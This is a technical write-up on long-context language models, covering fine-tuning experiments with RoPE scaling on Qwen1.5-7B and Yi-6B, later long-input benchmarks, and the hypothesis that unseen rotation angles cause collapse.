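This experiment uses Qwen1.5-7B and Yi-6B, both without chat training. Qwen1.5-7B has a default window of 32k tokens. Yi-6B's default window is only 4k, the same as its pretraining length, but its RoPE base is very large, at 5 million.

Wei and colleagues trained the models on about 9,000 excerpts from other novels with summaries, each 2k to 4k tokens long. They joined these at random into sequences of 14k to 18k tokens (about 16k on average) or 30k to 34k tokens (about 32k on average). Joining gives the model practice at high token positions without anyone having to write summaries for long texts. The team suspected that the models had already acquired some long-context ability in pretraining and that this training only needed to activate it.

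They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the model's large matrices unchanged and trains a small correction to each, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. At the study's rank of 8, correcting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. They fully trained the layers that turn tokens into vectors and those that normalise the vectors.

The 16k runs lasted 400 to 500 steps with 16 sequences per step, or somewhat over 100 million tokens. Xiong and colleagues used far more, 400 billion tokens, when they raised Llama 2's RoPE base. The 32k runs started from a model already trained for 300 steps at 16k and added 200 to 300 steps with 8 sequences per step. They therefore differ from the 16k runs in the amount of training as well as in sequence length.

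Even without any rescaling, the 16k training had a large effect:

| Model | Stage | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | As released | 8.8 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Yi-6B | After 16k training | 16.8 | 15.6 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | As released | 12.1 | 10.9 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | After 16k training | 18.4 | 16.1 | 11.4 | 3.1 |

Yi-6B improved at every length, including 128k, which is 32 times its pretraining length and about eight times the length of the new training sequences. Qwen1.5-7B improved at the three shorter lengths, but its score stayed near 3 at 128k. Wei and colleagues think that Qwen1.5-7B mainly learned to follow the instruction, whereas Yi-6B already had the potential to handle longer contexts because of its large base, and the training brought it out.

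Yi-6B scores 9.0 at 128k, a loss of 46%, which is larger than any commercial model's. That score is an average, so it may combine acceptable summaries with useless ones. The study found that output quality had already dropped noticeably at 64k, where many summaries got stuck in repetition.

The chat versions did worse after the same training. Yi-6B-Chat scored 6.0 at 128k, and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat fell to 8.5 at 64k, where more of its outputs were repetitive from start to finish.

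### Scaling rescues one model and harms the other

The team then repeated the training with the position encoding rescaled. Both models received PI with s = 2, 4, 8 and 16 and NTK-aware scaling with s = 2, 8 and 16. Yi-6B also received YaRN with s = 16. These are the main results after 16k training:

| Model | Scaling | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | None | 18.4 | 16.1 | 11.4 | 3.1 |
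| Qwen1.5-7B | PI, s = 8 | 17.4 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | PI, s = 16 | 16.7 | 14.9 | 13.3 | 12.1 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | NTK-aware, s = 8 | 18.4 | 16.2 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| Yi-6B | None | 16.8 | 15.6 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| Yi-6B | PI, s = 8 | 16.2 | 14.4 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Yi-6B | PI, s = 16 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 4.1 |
| Yi-6B | NTK-aware, s = 8 | 17.5 | 15.2 | 12.7 | 5.1 |
| Yi-6B | YaRN, s = 16 | 17.5 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 5.8 |

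Without scaling, Qwen1.5-7B collapses at 128k, scoring only 3.1. NTK-aware scaling with s = 8 raises that score to 13.3 without lowering the score at 16k. With that setting, the model's score falls 28% from 16k to 128k, about the same as for the commercial models. PI with s = 8 does nearly as well at 128k but lowers the 16k score by one point.

The same methods make Yi-6B's already weak score at 128k collapse, from 9.0 for the unscaled model to 5.8 with YaRN and 4.1 with PI at s = 16. The harm is specific to the longest group. At 64k, YaRN scores highest, with 14.1 compared with 12.4 for the unscaled model, so someone who tested only up to that length would have chosen it.

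Training on 32k sequences raises most scores at 128k but leaves the contrast in place:

| Scaling | Qwen1.5-7B, 16k training | Qwen1.5-7B, 32k training | Yi-6B, 16k training | Yi-6B, 32k training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 4.1 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| PI, s = 2 | 7.4 | 12.3 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| PI, s = 4 | 12.7 | 13.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| PI, s = 8 | 12.8 | 14.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| PI, s = 16 | 12.1 | 13.8 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
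| NTK-aware, s = 2 | 2.9 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| NTK-aware, s = 8 | 13.3 | 13.7 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| NTK-aware, s = 16 | 12.6 | 14.5 | 5.1 | 6.1 |

All scores in this table are for the 128k excerpts. Every rescaled version of Yi-6B scores well below the unscaled model, regardless of method, scaling factor or training length. Every rescaled version of Qwen1.5-7B improves on the unscaled model except NTK-aware scaling with s = 2 after 16k training. That method stretches most pairs by less than s, so it falls short sooner than PI does at the same setting. Qwen1.5-7B's best score, 14.5, nearly matches Gemini 1.5 Pro's 14.6, although Gemini had no special training for this task.

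Wei and colleagues advise caution with interpolation on models whose base is already large, and conclude that fine-tuning without it is stable and straightforward. This is good advice for Yi-6B, but following it for Qwen1.5-7B, which also has a raised base, would have left that model at 3.1 or 4.1.

The study also varied YaRN's thresholds on Yi-6B. By default, YaRN fully stretches 37 of the model's 64 rotary pairs and leaves 13 unchanged. Lowering the upper threshold from 32 turns to 4 leaves 22 of the fast pairs unchanged, by YaRN's formula, and gave scores of 17.7, 16.0, 13.6 and 5.7 from 16k to 128k. Lowering the lower threshold from 1 turn to 0.1 reduces the fully stretched pairs to 27 and gave 17.0, 14.3, 11.5 and 5.5. Compared with default YaRN, the only gain is 0.2 points at 16k, and both variants are worse at 64k, although the study describes less interpolation as a slight improvement.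 None of the three settings prevents the collapse at 128k.

The gap between 3.1 and 13.3 is far too large to be an accident of training, and the team repeated each experiment at least three times. Small differences are less reliable, because the team reported the best of several checkpoints per run without giving any measure of the spread between runs. PI also started from a higher loss than the other methods and learned more slowly, increasingly so at larger s, so a few hundred steps may have been too few for it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that training all the weights instead of a low-rank correction might also change the results.

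The bigger limitation is that the experiment covers only one language and two models, both small and by now old. Yi-6B and Qwen1.5-7B differ in their training data and tokenizers as well as in their base and default window. The experiment shows that the same scaling can have opposite effects on two models, but not which of their differences is responsible.

### Where interpolation breaks on Yi-6B

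The scores for Yi-6B with PI contain a pattern that the 128k results alone don't reveal. With PI, positions stay within the model's 4k pretraining range up to an input length of 4k times s. After 16k training, the scores were:

| s | 4k × s | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8k | 17.2 | 15.0 | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 16k | 17.0 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 32k | 16.2 | 14.4 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
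| 16 | 64k | 16.1 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 4.1 |

With s = 4, the model works at 16k and breaks by 32k. With s = 8 it works at 32k and breaks by 64k, and with s = 16 it works at 64k and breaks by 128k. In each case, the longest length at which it works is 4k times s. A moderate factor can therefore be worse than a small or a large one. At 64k, s = 8 scores 5.7, while s = 2 and s = 16 both score about 12.

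The model with s = 2 doesn't follow the rule. It should break beyond 8k, but it still scores 12.6 at 64k. After 32k training, the model with s = 4 is also an exception, scoring 14.7 at 32k and 12.4 at 64k. The models with s = 8 and s = 16 still follow the rule. Scores drop from 15.0 to 8.1 beyond 32k for s = 8, and from 13.0 to 6.2 beyond 64k for s = 16.

In the two exceptions, the training positions reached 8k after division (16k divided by 2 and 32k divided by 4), well past the pretraining range. In every case that follows the rule, the divided positions ended at about 4k or earlier. Fine-tuning a moderate distance beyond the pretraining range may therefore have made a much larger range usable, although the study did not test this.

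Even that would not explain the 128k column. With s = 2, the last token of a 128k excerpt is treated as position 64k. The unscaled model has to handle position 128k and still scores 9.0, compared with 5.4 for the scaled model.

Qwen1.5-7B shows a similar pattern relative to its 32k window. After 16k training, the unscaled model drops from 16.1 at 32k to 11.4 at 64k. With s = 2 it scores 14.6 at 64k and then drops to 7.4 at 128k, while with s = 4 it holds up at 128k. Longer training again helps at greater lengths, and s = 2 scores 12.3 at 128k after 32k training.

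### A later test in two languages

*LongNovel* (2026), from the same university and company as *CNNSum*, adds English texts and newer models. It tests a related task, in which the model is given a novel excerpt and a summary and must judge whether the summary contains errors. The 600 test cases come from 29 Chinese novels and from English book chapters, and are grouped by length at 16k, 32k, 64k and 100k tokens. Models are scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on faulty summaries and their accuracy on sound ones. Guessing gives 0.5, and an output without a usable verdict counts as wrong, so a score near zero means the model has stopped doing the task.

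| Model | 16k | 32k | 64k | 100k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.525 | 0.077 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 0.715 | 0.542 | 0.210 | 0.310 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.568 | 0.608 | 0.533 | 0.480 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 0.773 | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |

Llama 3.1 collapses completely. A manual check of all its failures in *LongNovel* showed that the model had either repeated itself or written a new summary of the novel instead of judging the one it was given. The same symptoms appear in *CNNSum*.

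The cause is less clear. In *CNNSum*, the same Llama model, using its built-in long-context scaling, still scored 14.3 points at 32k. *LongNovel* applied YaRN to open models from the 32k group on, to extend them from 32k to 128k. If those models included Llama 3.1, which already had a 128k window, the extra scaling began at the same length where the model failed and may have caused the failure.

Qwen3-8B never collapsed, although it did little better than guessing without fine-tuning. Fine-tuned only on cases from the 16k and 32k groups, it still scored 0.760 at 100k. Fine-tuning on the same data raised Llama 3.1 to 0.715 at 16k but left it at 0.310 at 100k.

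## Do other tasks and newer models show the same collapse?

Older models also collapse on other tasks, mostly when the input is longer than their training length. Newer models' performance usually declines gradually up to 128k tokens. The strongest models of late 2026 routinely handle that length, at least for finding information in a text. Severe failures now tend to appear between 200k and 1M tokens.

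### RULER, a test from 2024

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 chat models on artificial tasks at six lengths from 4k to 128k tokens. Eight of the 13 tasks test retrieval. In these, the model must find a statement hidden in filler text, for example that the magic number for a certain word is 12345, and report the number. Three of these tasks hide a single item: a number among repeated filler sentences (the passkey test), a number among essays, or a 32-digit code among essays. Three more add decoys, and in two of them the whole text consists of decoys. The last two ask for four numbers at once.

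The other five tasks require more than looking something up. In variable tracking, assignments such as X2 = X1 are scattered through the text, and the model must name all five variables that share a value. Two aggregation tasks require the model to find the most frequent words in a long sequence. In the remaining two, the model answers questions about short passages placed among unrelated ones.

A model's score at a given length is its average accuracy over the 13 tasks, with 500 examples per task. Hsieh and colleagues count a length as effective if the score exceeds 85.6%, which is what the chat version of Llama 2 7B reached at its full pretraining length of 4k. All 17 models had stated windows of at least 32k, but only about half passed at 32k. The threshold is a convention, and failing it can mean a slight decline or a total breakdown, so the scores themselves are more useful:

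| Model | Stated window | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 |
| GLM4-9B | 1M | 89.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128k | 87.4 | 84.7 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128k | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 128k | 94.1 | 79.8 | 53.7 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 64k | 90.9 | 84.7 | 31.7 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 32k | 75.4 | 49.0 | 13.8 |
| DBRX | 32k | 63.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

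Qwen2-72B fell from 94.1 at 32k to 79.8 at 64k and 53.7 at 128k. Its developers trained it on 32k sequences and relied on extrapolation for anything longer, so 128k was four times its training length. The decline is steep but hardly a collapse, since the model still got about half the answers right. DBRX did collapse. So did three smaller models with 32k windows, which scored between 43.6 and 63.0 at 32k and zero at 64k. Hsieh and colleagues don't describe the outputs behind these zeros, so a software limit may explain some of them.

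### The same model can pass one task and fail another

The breakdown by task shows how misleading a single test can be. The table includes the YaRN version of Llama 2 7B with a stated window of 128k, which Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned on 64k segments. Each cell gives the score at 64k and then at 128k:

| Task | Qwen2-72B | Mixtral-8x22B | YaRN Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey in repeated filler | 100 → 96.6 | 99.6 → 0 | 99.2 → 39.6 |
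| Number among essays | 99.8 → 56.4 | 99.6 → 24.2 | 86.6 → 20.0 |
| All eight retrieval tasks | 84.5 → 48.0 | 89.9 → 23.8 | 49.5 → 17.5 |
| Variable tracking | 95.2 → 79.0 | 96.4 → 0 | 20.9 → 0 |
| Aggregation | 78.5 → 70.3 | 83.3 → 69.7 | 17.0 → 2.1 |

At 128k tokens, Qwen2-72B retrieved 96.6% of passkeys but only 56.4% of numbers hidden among essays, so someone who tested it only with passkeys would have concluded that it works at that length.

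Mixtral's results are odder, because at 128k it found no passkeys but still scored 69.7 on aggregation. This is possibly because frequent words occur throughout the text, so a model can identify them from any large part of it. Hsieh and colleagues intended the aggregation tasks as a stand-in for summarisation, but caution that they could not check how well their artificial tasks predict performance on realistic ones. If a model can do well on these tasks using only part of the input, they are a weak stand-in for summarising novels, where each event may occur only once.

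The YaRN model is another reason to be cautious about early results. It found 99.4% of passkeys in its developers' own test but only 39.6% at 128k in RULER, a discrepancy that Hsieh and colleagues don't discuss. Its average over all tasks had already dropped from 77.3 at 4k to 38.6 at 64k, so the model had both a long decline within the length of its fine-tuning texts and a further fall beyond it.

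### Failures within the training length

Hsieh and colleagues also compared several versions of LWM, a 7B model, trained to different context lengths. Performance fell by a roughly equal amount with each doubling of the input within the training length. It dropped abruptly beyond that length, for example when the version trained to 128k received 256k tokens. Because the versions are the same size and come from the same series, comparing them gives better evidence that training length matters than comparing unrelated models.

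Positions beyond the training length can't explain every drop. Llama 3.1 70B was trained at 128k, yet it lost 22 points between 64k and 128k, while the 8B version lost only 8. The 70B model's aggregation score fell from 97.1 at 32k to 66.3 at 64k and 39.8 at 128k.

Models can also copy text from their input at lengths within their training range, so copying alone does not show that a model has passed its training length. Some RULER tasks begin with a solved example. On one of the word-frequency tasks at 128k, over 80% of Yi-34B-200K's output was a string copied from that example, which never happened with short inputs. When Hsieh and colleagues removed the example, the model copied the beginning of the text instead. This resembles the copied passages in *CNNSum*, but Yi-34B-200K was trained at lengths up to 200k tokens, and its average score at 128k was still 77.3.

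### Questions about documents, from 32k to 200k tokens

The models tested in RULER date from 2023 and 2024. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models, most of them newer. A program generated fictional facts, stored them in a database and produced documents from templates, so the correct answer to every question was known in advance. Some questions concern a single document, and some require counting or comparing across many. Others are about people or details that do not appear in the documents, and the model should say so.

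Roig tested all 35 models at 32k tokens, 26 at 128k and 11 at 200k, leaving out any length that a model doesn't natively support. This excludes failures like DBRX's, which came from running the model past its supported length, but the study doesn't report training lengths.

From 32k to 128k, the median loss in overall accuracy was 10.4 percentage points. The spread was wide:

| Model | 32k | 128k | 200k |
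|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.5 | 90.5 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 93.9 | 87.9 | 82.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 57.1 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.8 | 58.3 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 | 38.4 | not tested |

Each score comes from the temperature that worked best for that model at that length, so the scores slightly overstate performance. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than the most probable next token.

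No model fell to near zero at 128k, and most of the losses look gradual, although two lengths are too few to show whether a decline is gradual or sudden. Part of the loss comes from the questions getting harder, because a longer input contains more documents to count and compare. Between 32k and 200k, Qwen3 Coder 480B dropped from 93.1 to 60.7 on questions across documents but only from 92.9 to 81.7 on questions about one document.

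GLM 4.6 comes closest to a collapse. It was among the best models at 128k but the worst of the eleven at 200k, a length it supports. At 200k it mostly gave finished but false answers, whereas the failures in *CNNSum* were loops and copied passages. It invented answers to 71.6% of the questions about things not in the documents, up from 13.8% at 128k. It still answered 57.9% of the single-document questions correctly, so it could use at least some of the text.

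Endless output did occur in Roig's data, much more often with greedy decoding (temperature 0) than at temperature 1. At 128k, Llama 3.1 8B ran on until the output limit in 14% of its answers at temperature 0 and 2% at temperature 1. For GLM 4.6 at 200k, the rates were 4.6% and 0.1%. *CNNSum* used greedy decoding for the open models, so some of its loops might have disappeared with another setting. Changing the temperature would not have removed GLM 4.6's false answers, since it did badly at 200k at every temperature.

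### Calculations across a million tokens

In *CorpusQA*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test of whether a model uses its whole input. They joined real documents about companies, universities and property into one long text and asked questions that depend on all of them, such as which companies have higher basic than diluted earnings per share. To get reliable answers, they collected the relevant figures in a table and computed each answer with a database query. The models received the documents but not the table, and another language model judged whether their answers matched the computed ones.

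There are 329 questions at each length. The texts in the 128k set average 92,500 tokens and those in the 1M set 905,000. All eight models in the main comparison handled the shorter set reasonably well, with scores from 69.6 (Qwen3-30B-Thinking) to 82.0 (GPT-5). Three of them also accept a million tokens:

| Model | 128k set | 1M set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.8 | 37.3 |
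| MiniMax-M1 | 71.0 | 11.6 |

MiniMax-M1's drop is large enough to count as a collapse, but nothing was measured between the two sets, so it could have happened at one length or gradually across the whole range. All three models were tested within their stated context windows, but *CorpusQA* does not report their training lengths.

The questions themselves are much harder at longer lengths. A human expert who tried twelve questions per set, with 90 minutes for each, got 75% right at 128k and 50% at 1M, and ran out of time or gave up on a third of the longer ones. Twelve questions is a very small sample, but the expert's drop was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of position encoding, so it can't show that position encoding caused Gemini's decline. Reasoning also makes a large difference at a fixed length. At 128k, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before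 answering scored 78.1, while the ordinary instruction-following version scored 61.4.

### Summaries of documents with images

*MMLDSum-LLM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest recent equivalent to *CNNSum*, but it stops at 64k tokens. Zhang, Yang and colleagues collected 5,149 reports, papers, manuals and other documents containing text and images, and had models summarise them in Chinese. Their most informative measure breaks the model's summary and a reference summary into single factual claims. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the reference supports, recall is the share of the reference's claims that the model's summary covers, and F1 combines the two into a number between 0 and 1. Unlike ROUGE-L, this measure gives credit for a correct fact expressed in different words.

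| Model | Stated window | 4k | 16k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 128k | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1M | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 128k | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 128k | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 32k | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 128k | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The decline is gradual, and most of it happens by 16k. GPT-5 scored the same at 32k and 64k. A few models improved with length, such as Qwen3-VL-32B, which rose from 0.58 at 4k to 0.70 at 64k. Each length group contains different documents, which may explain some of these changes. Phi-4-Multimodal scored poorly at every length, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its limited Chinese.

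Most of these models were well within their stated windows, but the paper gives no training lengths. InternVL3.5-14B, an exception with a 32k window, did as well at 64k as at 16k. It is unclear whether it read the whole document, since software may have cut the input to fit. Software did cut the input to Step-1o-Vision, which also has a 32k window, so that model has no result at 64k.

These results are encouraging for summarisation up to 64k tokens, but they don't cover 128k, where Yi-1.5-34B-32K collapsed in *CNNSum*. The task also differs from summarising a novel because of how the reference summaries were made. Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised chunks of about 3,000 tokens and merged the results, so the references favour local facts over connections between distant parts.

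### The strongest models in late 2026

Developers of the leading models now publish long-context results starting at the lengths where older tests ended. A common test is MRCR v2, which OpenAI developed. The text contains eight very similar items, such as poems on the same topic, and the model has to reproduce a particular one, say the fourth. It must therefore track order as well as find matching text.

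In early 2026, scores on this test still depended heavily on input length. CodingFleet, a website about coding models, lists GPT-5.4 at 97.3% for inputs of 4k to 8k tokens and 86.0% for 64k to 128k, and its successor GPT-5.5 at 98.1% and 83.1%. Both declines are gradual. Models differed far more at 1M tokens, where AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* reports 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 25.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

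By September the long end had improved a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores for two successive models:

| Model | 256k to 512k | 512k to 1M |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model has a 1M-token window and that OpenAI has already replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, commented that OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's ongoing challenges. That seems fair for retrieval, since a model that makes no errors between 256k and 512k tokens should have little trouble at 128k.

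Tasks that require several linked steps are still harder at a million tokens. GraphWalks fills the input with a list of connections between points in a network. In its harder version, the model has to follow connections outward from a starting point over several steps. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports F1 scores (out of 100) of 91.1 at 256k tokens and 79.4 at 1M for Claude Mythos 5, compared with 85.9 and 68.1 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at 1M when it only had to identify the points that lead directly to a given one. The model can evidently find individual connections in a text of that length but loses accuracy when it has to chain them.

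None of these declines is evidence about position encoding. The scores are also not direct evidence about summarising a novel, which requires selecting events as well as finding them. In *LongNovel*, which is closer to that task, DeepSeek-v4-flash judged summaries as well at 100k tokens as at 32k.

Some of the larger token counts describe long tasks rather than a single context window. Anthropic writes that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks, where it uses its own notes, but the model's documentation page, *Claude Fable 5*, gives a window of 1M tokens. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra in its coding tool, where the model keeps notes from one window to the next and can search the earlier ones. Such tasks can run far beyond a single window, but they don't test whether the model can read millions of tokens at once.

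## Does collapse come from rotations the model never saw in training?

The leading explanation for collapse is that the slow rotary pairs reach angles at long distances that never occurred in training, which makes the attention scores erratic. Wei and colleagues had something like this in mind when they blamed positions beyond the training range for the broken summaries. One can use this explanation to calculate the length at which a given model should fail, then check that length against measurements.

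Suppose, for example, that the slowest pair in Llama 2 adds 5 to the attention score of two neighbouring tokens. Within the pretraining length of 4,096 tokens, this pair turns only 27 degrees, so its contribution stays above about 4.5, and the model can learn to use it as a nearly constant signal that the two tokens belong together. At a distance of 27,200 tokens, the pair has turned 180 degrees and subtracts 5 instead. This drop of 10 in the score divides the token's attention weight, relative to the others, by about 22,000. For another query and key, the score might rise instead and give an irrelevant token nearly all the weight.

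### The critical dimension

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, counted the coordinates that are safe from this problem. If a pair completes a turn within the training length, it has already passed through every angle, and no greater distance can produce a new one. The critical dimension is the number of coordinates in such pairs. For a training length L, a base b and a head with d coordinates, it is

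critical dimension = 2 · ⌈(d/2) · log_b(L / 2π)⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up and the factor 2 is there because each pair has two coordinates. For Llama 2 (d = 128, b = 10,000, L = 4,096), the expression inside the brackets is 45.03, which rounds up to 46 pairs, or 92 coordinates. The other 36 coordinates belong to 18 pairs that never complete a turn in pretraining.

Now suppose that a developer raises the base to B after pretraining and fine-tunes the model at the original length. Every pair except the first slows down. The model has learned the full circle for the 46 complete pairs, so new distances bring no new angles there. The 18 incomplete pairs are reliable only up to the angles that they reached in pretraining. The limit that Liu and colleagues propose is the new wavelength of the first incomplete pair:

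limit = 2π · B^(critical dimension / d)

With B = 1,000,000 this is 2π · 1,000,000^(92/128), or about 129,000 tokens.

The figure is approximate. Without the rounding from 45.03 to 46 pairs, the same formula gives about 105,000 tokens. Applying the reasoning literally gives about 112,000 tokens, the length at which the first incomplete pair, with the new base, reaches the 0.87 of a turn it made in pretraining. These differences would hardly matter at most lengths, but here the estimates fall on both sides of 110,000 tokens, so the law doesn't settle whether such a model should handle that length.

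When a model is fine-tuned on longer sequences, the limit follows the formula only if the base is above a critical value; otherwise, the limit is the fine-tuning length. This critical base depends on the fine-tuning length and is about 72,000 for Llama 2 fine-tuned at 16k.

### Evidence from Llama 2

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models for 1,000 steps on 4k sequences with many bases and measured perplexity on books of up to 100k tokens. The original base of 10,000 extrapolated worst. With larger bases, perplexity stayed low up to a clear limit and then rose steeply, and the limits matched the formula well.

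Smaller bases also helped, which is harder to explain without unseen rotations. A smaller base makes the slow pairs rotate faster. At bases of 2,608, 1,304 and 652, the slowest pair covers about a quarter, a half and a whole turn respectively within 4,096 tokens. Lowering the base from 10,000 to 8,000 helped only slightly, but the gains became much larger below 2,608. With a base of 500, every pair completes a turn in training, and the sharp limit disappeared.

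The contrast is clearest in two versions of Llama 2 7B that the team fine-tuned on 16k sequences. Their perplexities on books were:

| Base | 128k | 256k | 512k | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.49 | 12.41 | 23.99 | 51.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.07 | 76.82 | 1,756 | 4,915 |

The version with the large base does better at 128k but breaks down beyond that, close to the limit the law predicts. The version with the small base gets steadily worse but never breaks down. However, its perplexity makes it look more capable than it is. It scored 0 on a retrieval task that required recalling the topic of an earlier conversation from inputs of up to 16k tokens, while the version with the large base scored 41. Avoiding unseen rotations evidently isn't enough to make a model useful on long texts.

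Liu and colleagues also changed the suspect coordinates directly. When they capped the position at 4,096 for only the last 36 coordinates, attention scores became much steadier in all but one head, and Llama 2 7B extrapolated better. In another test, they deleted those coordinates and fine-tuned the model, which then worked beyond 20,000 tokens, much further than a model fine-tuned the same way with all its coordinates. These tests are stronger evidence than the match with the formula because they change only the incomplete pairs.

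The trimmed model still had a limit on input length. Sharpening attention as the input grows raised that limit a good deal, but it did almost nothing for the untrimmed model. So there seems to be a second problem, which shows up only once the unseen rotations are removed.

Nearly all of this evidence is perplexity from a single model family with an original base of 10,000. The two models that Wei and colleagues fine-tuned offer a check on whether it carries over to summaries and to models with other bases.

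### Counting the pairs in Yi-6B

Yi-6B has the same head size and pretraining length as Llama 2 but a base of 5,000,000. The formula gives 64 · log₅,₀₀₀,₀₀₀(4,096 / 2π) = 26.9, so 27 of the 64 pairs complete a turn within 4k tokens and 37 do not. YaRN's default settings fully stretch exactly the pairs that make less than one turn, and *CNNSum* reports that they fully stretch 37 pairs in Yi-6B. The paper's main text once gives the base as 50,000,000, but that would leave 40 pairs incomplete, so the 5,000,000 in its appendix must be correct.

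The number of incomplete pairs doesn't measure how far each pair turns beyond its trained range. By that number alone, Yi-6B's 37 incomplete pairs would suggest that it is worse off than Llama 2, which has 18. But Yi-6B's slowest pair turns only 0.06 degrees in 4k tokens and 1.9 degrees in 128k, and both angles are so small that the pair's contribution hardly changes. Pair 40 goes from 15 degrees to more than a full turn, so its contribution changes substantially. Of the 37 incomplete pairs, 16 stay below a quarter turn even at 128k, while every pair in Llama 2 makes at least two full turns over that distance.

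The scaling law is of little help with this model because the limit it predicts depends on when the developers set the base. If they pretrained Yi-6B with a base of 10,000 and raised it to 5,000,000 afterwards, the limit is about 410,000 tokens. If the base was 5,000,000 from the start, the limit is about 4,000 tokens. *CNNSum* says that Yi extends its context by base scaling, which suggests a later change, but it doesn't say when the developers set the base.

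Neither figure fits the scores, since the released chat version broke down between 16k and 32k tokens. A later experiment suggests that using a large RoPE base from the start of training gives little protection by itself. Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, pretrained a 3B model on 4k sequences with a base of 500,000. The model scored 46.2 on the RULER tests at 4k and 0.1 at 8k.

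### Testing the explanation on Yi and Qwen

*CNNSum* found that rescaling kept Qwen1.5-7B from collapsing at 128k but made Yi-6B worse. If unseen rotations cause the collapse, this difference should depend on whether training covered the rescaled positions. Position interpolation (PI) is the easiest method to check because it divides all positions by the same factor s.

Yi-6B saw positions up to 4k in pretraining. Fine-tuning on 16k sequences added positions up to about 16k/s, which goes past 4k only for the unscaled model and for s = 2. Multiplying the highest trained position by s gives the longest input that training covered. That is 16k tokens for s = 1, 2 and 4 (where s = 1 means no rescaling), 32k for s = 8 and 64k for s = 16. Lined up by this length, the ROUGE-L scores are:

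| s | Covered input length | At that length | At twice the length | At 4 times | At 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16k | 16.8 | 15.6 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 16k | 17.2 | 15.0 | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 16k | 17.0 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 32k | 14.4 | 5.7 | 4.1 | – |
| 16 | 64k | 12.0 | 4.1 | – | – |

No version of Yi-6B with PI or without rescaling collapsed while its positions stayed within the trained range, either in the first round or after fine-tuning on 32k sequences. Across both rounds, training covered all positions in 19 combinations of s and input length, and the lowest score among them is 12.0.

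Qwen1.5-7B follows the same pattern if it was trained at its default window length of 32k. Training would then cover inputs up to 32k tokens without rescaling and up to 64k with s = 2, and the model's performance drops sharply just beyond those lengths. With s = 4 or more, training would cover 128k, and the model shows no sharp drop at that length.

If this explanation is right, much of the contrast between the models comes from the choice of scale factors. Qwen1.5-7B needs s = 4 to bring 128k tokens into its trained range, while Yi-6B needs s = 32. Wei and colleagues tested only up to 16. Nobody has tested PI with s = 32 on Yi-6B, but it should prevent the collapse at 128k, though perhaps with worse performance on shorter texts.

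YaRN's results on Yi-6B mostly fit the idea that unseen rotations cause collapse. With a scale factor of s = 16, YaRN keeps the pairs that don't complete a full rotation in training within their trained range of angles up to 64k tokens, and the model collapsed only beyond that length. A variant that stretched ten of these pairs by less than the full factor did worse at 64k. But it also did worse at 32k, where its angles were still within the trained range, so unseen rotations can't be the only reason it did worse.

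### What unseen rotations leave unexplained

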